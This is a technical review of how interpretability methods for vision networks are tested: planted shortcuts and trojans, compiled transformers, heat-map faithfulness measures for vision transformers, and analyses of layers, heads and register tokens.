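An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps that differed between the two kinds of network, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper's rule of thumb counts as weak. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods would not reveal the shortcut. This seems right for an engineer who has no matching network without the shortcut for comparison, but it depends on how people use the maps and doesn't follow from the similarity scores alone. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studied the same problem with a measure meant to compare all types of explanation, and concluded more favourably that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

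Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but missed the blur even then. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. People without a warning did not reject a faulty classifier. Their median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. Among those with a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected it, with a median of 2. In this study, explanations helped people more when they already suspected a problem.

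### Planted trojans

A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, by altering or relabelling a small fraction of its training images. Four trojans responded to a picture pasted onto the image, such as a smiley face, which made the network answer "bullfrog". Four responded to a change in the style of the whole image, and four to an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

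Researchers tested interpretability tools on a network trained to give chosen answers when an image contained certain triggers. They first gave 16 heat-map tools images with trigger pictures pasted in and measured how well each map matched the picture's location. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. A second experiment tested nine tools that generate images to produce a chosen answer. For example, forks triggered the answer "cicada", so a working tool's images for "cicada" should look something like forks. The researchers showed the generated images to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine together, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. The best single tool reached 49%, and no tool generally worked for triggers based on an image's style.

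*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of opening the benchmark to other teams. One team set a new record on the original 12 trojans. The competition also included four secret trojans, for which entrants knew the wrong answer but not the trigger. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is probably the best result for interpretability tools on planted answers in vision. But both successful entries compared the altered network with an untouched one, which an engineer would rarely have, and knowing the wrong answer spared the teams a search through 1,000 classes. Participants in the original survey also had to choose a trigger, so the 49% is a hit rate and doesn't measure how often people would wrongly conclude from the same images that a sound network had a trojan.

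### Networks with a known algorithm

A trojan is one known rule planted in a network whose other workings remain unknown. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network's whole mechanism is known. One program calculates, at each position in a sequence of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the sequence x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward block writes a 1 for every "x" and a 0 for every other letter into one dimension of the residual stream, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the positions so far. The network also has an attention block and a feed-forward block that do nothing, so any tool that identifies either as important is wrong.

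Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the original program from the weights of a transformer compiled with Tracr. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. But most weights in a compiled network are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, whereas a trained network probably packs many features into overlapping directions.

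Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to combine a known mechanism with realistic weights. Their 86 small transformers learn by gradient descent, but the training forces them to follow a given circuit. The training uses activation patching, inserting a component $V$'s activation on one input, $s$, into the run on another, $b$. The output, $N(b, s, V)$, must match the output of the known program $P$ after the same swap in the corresponding variable. If a component $U$ is outside the circuit, the swap must leave the correct answer for $b$, written $y_b$, unchanged:

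$$N(b,s,V) \approx P(b,s,V), \qquad N(b,s,U) \approx y_b$$

Without the second condition, components outside the circuit also affected the answer. With both conditions, the networks passed every swap in the validation data, and their weights were distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). The benchmark thus separated two methods that had shown no significant difference in earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had found by hand. A gradient-based method called edge attribution patching performed poorly in its basic form, but an improved version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

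### Are planted mechanisms too easy?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be simpler than one a network learns by itself. Casper and colleagues accept much of this objection. Networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary faults. Each InterpBench model performs a single small task, and the largest circuit among them has only a few steps. A tool that does well on these models could still fail on a classifier with 1,000 classes.

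Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is useful for ruling tools out, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a large model. This is a good argument if the planted network is easier in every relevant way, but it may not be. The gradients in InterpBench models are very small, possibly because of the demanding training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this could explain the poor results of some gradient-based tools, which might do better on an ordinary network. The planted answer is also less certain than it sounds, because components outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them.

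The results on images suggest that the strength of an association doesn't determine whether a tool can find it. Several methods helped people identify the object triggers, which worked on only 31% to 43% of images, but people mostly failed to identify the style triggers, which worked on 82% to 100%. Adebayo and colleagues' blur was similarly hard to detect. Style and blur are spread over much of the image, so a heat map has no single place to highlight and a generated picture has no object to show. Many natural shortcuts, such as lighting or the texture left by a particular scanner, may also be spread out, and for these the planted tests may not be too easy.

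Researchers can also compare how well a tool works on planted and natural faults. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a programme that ran a public contest for trojan detectors. It includes separate experiments on whether the detectors had become too specialised and how well they worked on "natural trojans", which nobody had planted.

For vision transformers, the larger problem is a lack of tests. The image classifiers in the shortcut and trojan studies above were all convolutional, and Tracr and InterpBench work with sequences of symbols. Few later tests appear to plant known answers in vision transformers, although FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts, offers a related check on heat maps. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026) includes an overview of mechanistic work on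 ViTs that lists attribution, sparse features, steering and circuit discovery, but no benchmark with planted mechanisms.

Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to ViTs, because attention mixes the contents of distant patches. Planting trojans in a ViT should be straightforward, since it only requires changing the training images. A compiled ViT would be much harder to build, because Tracr requires a written program and nobody has one for recognising objects such as zebras.

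## Do heat maps show what a vision transformer used?

A heat map for a ViT-B/16 gives each of the 196 patches a score, which should reflect how much that patch contributed to a class score such as "zebra". Researchers calculate the scores in several ways, and the results often conflict. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

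### Reading the attention weights

The simplest map, raw attention, uses only the last layer. It averages the class token's attention to each patch over the heads, which gives one number per patch. But attention in earlier layers has already mixed information from different patches, so a high weight on a position may have little to do with what the photograph shows there.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace the mixture back to the original patches. Let $A_\ell$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and let the identity matrix $I$ stand for the copy of each token that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Starting from $R_0 = I$, rollout computes

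$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}$$

so in a ViT-B/16 the final $R_{12}$ is a product of 12 matrices. The class token's row of $R_{12}$ is the map. If the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, and patch A gave patch B a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, this route adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to B's score. The matrix product adds up all such routes.

Neither calculation measures contribution. An attention weight sets how much of a patch's value vector a head copies, but the effect on the class score also depends on what that vector contains. Let $u$ be the direction in a head's value vectors that raises the zebra score. Patch $j$ then contributes its attention weight times $u \cdot v_j$, as in this invented example:

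| Patch | Attention weight | $u \cdot v_j$ | Contribution to the zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Flank | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Sky | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |

An attention map would make the grass look three times as important as the flank, although the flank contributes almost seven times as much. It also couldn't show that the sky lowers the score, because attention weights are never negative. The map is the same for every class, so it can't show why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse". Rollout also ignores the feed-forward blocks and assumes that attention and the residual stream matter equally in every layer.

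*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) benchmarked 13 methods on eight networks. On a ViT-B/16, rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the labelled object on 64% of images, while a random pixel would on about 61%.

### Following the score backwards

Other methods start from the class score and work back towards the pixels. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM instead uses the gradient at a late layer. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions, then uses these averages as weights to add the channels into one coarse map.

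In 2021 Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf combined gradients with attention. One of their methods multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight and discards negative products. It then averages over heads and accumulates the result through the layers, much as rollout does. The gradient makes the map specific to a class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Each layer passes its relevance $R$ back to the layer below in proportion to what each input contributed, so the total should stay the same:

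$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_i R_i^{(\ell+1)} = s_c$$

Attention complicates this because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, gives half the relevance to each factor and approximates the softmax by a linear function. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that this softmax rule preserved only 0.29 of the relevance. Treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through the values preserved 0.82.

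*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the problem with gradients to a few operations. For a linear function $f(x) = wx$, the input times the gradient is exactly $f(x)$, so the attribution accounts for the whole output. If a network multiplies two such functions, the same calculation gives twice their product, and if it divides one by the other, the calculation gives zero. Layer normalisation involves such a division. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is nearly zero, however much the output matters to the class score.

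LibraGrad changes only the backward calculation, so the network's predictions stay the same. It treats the denominator in each normalisation, the attention weights and the gates in the activation functions as constants. Mehri and colleagues applied it to FullGrad+, which adds up input-times-gradient scores from every layer, and tested the maps by deleting the highest-scoring parts of images first. On a ViT-B, the average score over four datasets rose from 48.1 to 62.8. Random maps scored 26.9, rollout 35.1, AttnLRP 40.6, raw attention 43.1 and a method by Chefer and colleagues 53.4. In another network, leaving out the normalisation correction lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, a larger drop than from leaving out any other single correction.

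Mehri and colleagues' own results include exceptions to the improvement they call universal. On medical X-rays, for example, the correction lowered the deletion score of plain input-times-gradient maps from 25.5 to 21.6. Because the method holds the attention weights constant, it credits a patch for the information it supplied but not for drawing attention to itself or to another patch. These scores date from 2024, and neither of the 2026 comparisons by Nishankar and colleagues includes LibraGrad, although HiLRP makes similar corrections.

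### Deleting and inserting patches

If a map is right, deleting the patches it ranks highest should lower the class score quickly, and deleting those it ranks lowest should barely matter. Consider a photograph with four parts: flank, head, grass and sky. The network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9. Map 1 ranks the parts in the order just given, and map 2 puts the head before the flank. The table gives the probability after each deletion, and the area under the resulting curve when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1:

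| Order of deletion | None | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, most important first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Map 1, least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.700 |
| Map 2, most important first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Map 2, least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.625 |

Subtracting the first area from the second gives map 1 a score of 0.375. Map 2 gets 0.25, so map 1 ranks the parts better. Insertion tests start from a blank image and add the most important parts first. If both tests fill blanks the same way, insertion produces the same images as deleting the least important parts first, but in reverse order.

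*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) applies this difference of areas to vision transformers, setting an image's 196 patches to zero one at a time. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, a version of LRP scored 0.340, the attention-guided method AGCAM scored 0.369, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382. BiCAM's lead came entirely from the half of the test that removes the least important patches first. AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first.

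Deletion can mislead because an image full of blank squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares themselves may lower the network's score, whatever they cover. The test also uses only the order of the map's scores, not their size. Deleting a single part of the image can understate that part's importance when another part makes up for the loss, as can happen when ablating a single feature.

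Deleting too little can hide differences between methods. Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used measure, changes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the network's score with the importance the map gave those pixels. In the August benchmark, the average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while correlations for single images typically varied by about 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues could not reject the possibility that all the methods performed equally well ($p = 0.57$). *HiLRP* attributes this to the robustness of modern architectures to masking, but the small number of pixels changed is at least as likely a cause. Each run changed 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and the correlations were just as close to zero for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. The patch-deletion scores above do show clear differences between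 methods.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the unfamiliar blank squares by training a new network on images that contain them. Sara Hooker and colleagues, who published it in 2019, removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image before retraining. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information. In their tests on convolutional networks, many popular methods did no better than random removal. But the new network may learn to use the ears once the stripes are gone, so accuracy could stay high even if the original network relied entirely on stripes. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. ROAR therefore measures which pixels contain information that a network could use, which may differ from what the original network used.

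### Randomising the weights

Replacing a network's learned weights with random ones should change any heat map that reflects what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks by randomising the layers one after another, from the output backwards. Some methods, notably guided backpropagation, kept producing almost the same maps. These maps looked convincing because they traced the edges in the photograph, as a simple edge detector would.

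The test is better for casting doubt on a map than for showing that it is correct. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative, noisy maps pass easily, because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. They also showed that a sound method's maps might change less than expected, because randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact, and channels with large activations will probably still strongly influence the output.

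Cedro and Chlebus (2026) ran a version of the check on two ViTs in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They randomised ten layers and calculated one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. On a ViT-B/16, the result ranged from 0.69 for Grad-CAM to 0.93 for GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between reference images and the real one. So all five methods depended on the learned weights.

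When they shuffled the pixels of the input instead, the Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. This may be because they measured the gradients after the last attention step. After that step, no patch can affect the class token, so if the classifier reads only that token, the gradient at every patch is zero. For this reason, Nishankar and colleagues measured the gradients before the last attention step in the August benchmark.

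### Overlap with the labelled object

Localisation tests compare a map with the place where a person has marked the object. The results for a ViT-B/16 in the August benchmark show how much depends on the measure:

| Method | Peak inside the object's box | Share of map inside the object's outline | Instability under small image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | not applicable |
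| Attention rollout | 0.64 | not measured | 0.09 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not measured | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on both localisation measures, yet almost half of its map lies outside the object. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately, does worse than chance on the first measure but more than twice as well as chance on the second. Rollout's maps are the most stable, but they are nearly uniform.

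Rankings also changed with the architecture. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, so a method's success on a convolutional network is weak evidence that it will work on a ViT. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box only 55% of the time. The better-supported explanation comes from the August benchmark, in which Nishankar and colleagues confirmed that the network has a final spatial map for Grad-CAM to read and found that the map's activity is unusually evenly spread. *HiLRP*, also by Nishankar and colleagues, instead attributes the result to the absence of such a map.

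A heat map can locate an object well even when the method that produced it doesn't work. In *HiLRP*, a fixed blob in the centre of the frame, drawn without looking at the image, beat every real method on two overlap measures, because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central. The same researchers applied AttnLRP to five newer ViTs for which it has no complete set of rules. In four of them, the relevance summed to zero, so the maps accounted for none of the class score, but their peaks still fell inside the object on 80% to 93% of images.

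Cedro and Chlebus used localisation to test whether larger models have better explanations. They applied five heat-map methods, none designed for transformers, to nine convolutional networks, a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/16, using photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. One measure, Relevance Rank Accuracy, is the share of the k top-scoring pixels that fall inside the object's outline, where k is the number of pixels in the outline. The other increases with positive scores inside the outline and negative scores outside it.

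Of 90 tests of scale, 48 found no significant difference. The largest model came first in 11 (12%), and smaller models matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that nobody should assume a larger model has better explanations. The results support that advice, but they are weaker evidence that scale makes no difference. A random map's expected rank accuracy equals the share of the image that the object covers, which is about 0.30 for the pets, and the two ViTs scored between 0.31 and 0.35. Maps this close to chance could hardly reveal an effect of scale, and the tests compared only one pair of ViTs.

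Both ViTs classified the pets almost perfectly, so it is unclear whether the maps or the networks were at fault for the low scores. A faithful map should score poorly on a localisation test when the network relied on the background. If a network took 80% of its evidence for "zebra" from the savannah, a correct map would put only 20% of its total on the animal. Scores were close to zero on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on cues outside the marked area. The maps could equally have been wrong, and the marked areas covered only 1.4% of the image on average. Editing the background and rerunning the network would help to distinguish these possibilities.

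### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset that makes such edits easy. It contains 50 species of computer-generated bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each part comes in several versions, such as four beaks and nine tails, which allow 2,592 combinations. Because the images are synthetic, a researcher can render the same bird in the same scene without its beak, for example.

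The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so that a bird without a beak is not an unfamiliar input. When the remaining parts fit several species, training treats all of those species as equally correct. This removes the main weakness of blank squares and, unlike ROAR, doesn't require training a new network for every heat map.

For each test image, Hesse and colleagues remove one part of the bird at a time and record how far the score for the correct species falls. They add up the heat map's scores within each part and correlate these sums with the drops. If removing the beak, wings and tail lowers the species score by 4, 2 and 1 points, a good map should have the highest sum for the beak and the lowest for the tail. To check whether the network is using the background, they separately remove background objects and count how many of them lower the species score by less than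 5%.

The designers know which parts distinguish the species, but a trained network might use only some of them. Hesse and colleagues therefore describe the measured drops as an estimate of the "ground truth", based on the simplifying assumption that the network processes each part separately. If the beak and the tail can substitute for each other, removing only one will make that part look unimportant. The cartoon birds are also much simpler than an image of a zebra in tall grass. In their August overview of benchmarks, Nishankar and colleagues list FunnyBirds as covering convolutional networks and plain ViTs, but none of the newer ViT designs.

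### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some limits apply however carefully researchers test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a heat map's score for a feature, such as a pixel, can tell a user how the model would respond if that feature changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs $\mu$:

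$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary within some range around its present value, and that the reference inputs include values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

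Completeness can give a pixel the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways when the pixel gets brighter. For example, the input might be a single pixel with brightness 1, compared with a reference of 0. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the pixel brightens. In model B, it rises to 2 at half brightness, then falls back to 1 and is still falling at full brightness. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the change in output, $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, in both models, even though brightening the pixel further would raise A's output and lower B's.

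Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model like this exists for any score and any local behaviour. Suppose a user has to tell two behaviours apart from the score alone. Call the user's chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour the specificity and the second the sensitivity, each measured on the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than flipping a coin.

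The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It doesn't cover rollout or Grad-CAM, which aren't complete, and it concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on networks trained on real images. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks and found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also did on images. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses around one input. But these image tests used convolutional networks and changed single pixels, and scores for whole patches might be more informative.

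*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that one closely predicts another. Neighbouring patches on a zebra's flank are close to collinear. Two equally accurate networks could rely on different patches, so faithful rankings would differ between them.

A gradient still correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, and most attribution methods are reliable for linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To test whether the flank matters, for example, one can replace the patches that cover it and see how the zebra score changes. Testing every patch of a ViT-B/16 separately takes 196 extra runs, and testing every pair takes another 19,110.

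## What do the layers and attention heads of a vision transformer do?

A ViT's final vector is a sum, so researchers can study the parts that add to it as well as the input pixels. Some experiments show only that a part contains certain information, others show that later steps use that information, and a few give partial evidence of the part's causal role.

### When a class becomes readable

A supervised ViT normally multiplies only one vector by its class matrix, the class token after the last layer. But all tokens in all layers have the same length, so a researcher can multiply any of them by this matrix and get a list of class scores. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, did this with seven supervised ViTs. If $E$ is the matrix whose rows are the class vectors $w_c$, and $x_i^\ell$ is token $i$ after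 layer $\ell$, the scores are

$$p_i^\ell = E\,x_i^\ell$$

They then ranked the 1,000 classes by score for each token. If $k$ classes rank above the correct one, the token gets $r = 1 - k/1000$. For example, a patch gets 0.95 if the correct class is "zebra" and it ranks 51st.

The average rose through the layers in all seven networks. After the last layer of a ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of the image tokens, although training had applied the class matrix only to the class token. In every network, more images had at least one such image token than were classified correctly, so the correct class can rank first for an image token even when the network misclassifies the image.

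Vilas and colleagues next set all attention between different image tokens to zero. The share of tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, which is about chance. Cutting the attention from image tokens to the class token had no effect. They conclude that image tokens can't develop class information in isolation, but this applies only to networks trained with attention. The small network that Murphy trained without attention classified images fairly well from separate patches.

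The feed-forward blocks made their strongest changes towards the correct class in or near the second-to-last layer, while attention started earlier and made weaker changes to more tokens. A simple explanation for the timing is that the class token last receives information from the patches in the final layer's attention step, so changes the final feed-forward block makes to the patches come too late to reach it. One of the seven networks classifies from the average of its patch tokens instead, and its feed-forward influence peaked in the last layer, as expected under this explanation.

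The projection shows that class information is present in a form the network's own output layer could read. The attention experiment adds that patches depend on each other to acquire this information. Neither result shows that the class token gets its answer from those patches. A more common method, the linear probe, trains a new classifier on each layer's tokens and has a similar weakness. In Vilas and colleagues' tests, probes often decoded the class more accurately than the projection did, but their scores were poor predictors of which tokens the network needed. The projection-based scores predicted this better, but they also used gradients, so the projection may not be the only reason for their success.

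### CLIP's image vector as a sum

CLIP has no class matrix, but its text encoder can put a label on almost any direction in its output space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to label parts of the image encoder. Let $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ be the attention that the class token pays to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, let $W^{\ell,h}$ be the matrix that turns a token into what the head copies, and let $P$ be the final projection into the space that images and texts share. The image vector is then

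$$M(I) = P x_0 + \sum_{\ell,h,i} c_{i,\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} P m_\ell, \qquad c_{i,\ell,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h} x_i^{\ell-1}$$

with a rescaling of each term to account for normalisation. Adding up $c_{i,\ell,h}$ over the patches gives one head's contribution, and adding it up over layers and heads gives one patch's contribution. The dot product of either with the text vector for "a photo of a zebra" measures how much it adds to the zebra score.

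To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet. Replacing the terms of every feed-forward block lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Replacing those of the early attention layers also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers replaced those of the last four attention layers as well.

They then labelled the 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14, using a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written mostly by ChatGPT. For each head, the TextSpan algorithm picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's list begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads have lists dominated by colours, numbers of objects or places. When they kept only the part of each head's output captured by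 its 60 best descriptions and set all other terms to their averages, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.3% normally. Random directions gave lower accuracy at every list size.

The labels also led to a prediction. Waterbirds is a set of photographs in which researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, and models often misclassify a waterbird on land. If the "location" heads supply the background, averaging out their contributions should help in the worst-affected group. It did, in three OpenCLIP models. The table gives the accuracy in that group:

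| Heads averaged out | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| 10 random heads (best of 5 tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

This is good evidence that CLIP uses what these heads contribute, although in the ViT-L/14 random heads account for 10 of the 25 points gained. It also partly shows that the heads have a causal role, since they add information about place to the image vector. How they extract that information from the earlier layers is still unknown. Gandelsman and colleagues also note that many heads have no single clear property.

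A head's importance may also depend on what happens to the rest of the network. *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied DINOv2 by treating each attention map as a graph and giving patches similar colours if they attend strongly to each other. Some heads produced smooth gradients across the image, some separated object from background, and some pairs of heads produced nearly identical pictures. Other heads, which the paper calls routers, singled out a few isolated patches. The paper suggests that routers collect and pass on context, but the pictures show only where attention goes.

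They also trained DINOv2 to work with just 24 heads, which were selected during training. When the training targets were class labels, 18 of the 24 heads were the same in every run for the Small model, and 20 for the Base model. When the targets were the original network's outputs, 14 were the same for the Small model and only 2 for the Base model. So a list of "the important heads" in the Base model can depend almost entirely on how someone retrains it.

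### Tokens that stop describing their patches

Attention maps of large ViTs often have bright spots in empty sky or on a bare wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these spots to a few unusually long token vectors in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.4% had norms above 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the others. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and mostly on patches that resembled their neighbours.

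Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens. The probes identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from an outlier token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. But they recovered the token's own position only 22.8% of the time from an outlier, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

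If so, the network should stop using patches for storage when it has somewhere else to store the information. Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few register tokens, which start from learned values and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared from supervised, CLIP-type and DINOv2 models trained this way. On one test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, although OpenCLIP's fell slightly.

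In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) replicated most of this for the largest DINOv2 model, but found that the general claims don't always hold. Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers in DINOv2 to large models, but the replication found more of them in a Base-sized OpenCLIP than in a Huge one. It also found that a bright spot in an attention map doesn't always coincide with a long vector. In PVT, a ViT that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, the outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for classification.

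Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a few neurons create the outliers. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at exactly those positions. The researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could even arrange outliers in a heart shape. Changing random neurons had little effect.

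They could also move the outliers out of the image and into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. This gave a trained model a register without retraining. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, and DINOv2's score on an object-finding test rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP again gained almost nothing on that test.

The evidence that these neurons determine where outliers form is fairly strong, but the role of the outliers themselves is less clear. The network needs them, since setting the neurons to zero without providing a replacement lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The probes show that outliers contain information about the whole image, but not that later layers retrieve it. Jiang and colleagues report that a constant bias in the attention calculation can take the outliers' place. If so, the outliers may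 matter mainly because they receive attention, and the information they store may be incidental. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found no clear benefit from giving a classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch.

Outliers erase what was in their patch. When Jiang and colleagues moved them onto misleading words written across photographs, such as a "phone" label on an apple, the share of images that CLIP misclassified because of the words fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the words worked equally well.

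The 20% loss also shows that the sum in the previous section can miss large indirect effects. Replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward blocks to the image vector with their averages lowered an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 3 points, but a few neurons in those blocks matter far more through their effect on later attention. Part of the difference may arise because the neurons were set to zero rather than to their averages.

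### Comparing two objects

A network that only adds up evidence from textures and parts could produce most of the results so far. It would struggle to judge whether two objects are the same, because no particular texture or part indicates sameness. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ViTs on pictures of simple coloured shapes, each placed inside a fixed set of patches. In the easier task, the network had to decide whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In the harder task, it saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs had the same relation, meaning that both matched or neither did. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

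On the harder task, attention in the CLIP model followed the order in which a person might solve it. In the early layers, patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked next, at layer 5, followed by attention to the other pair. The first version of DINO did not show this sequence.

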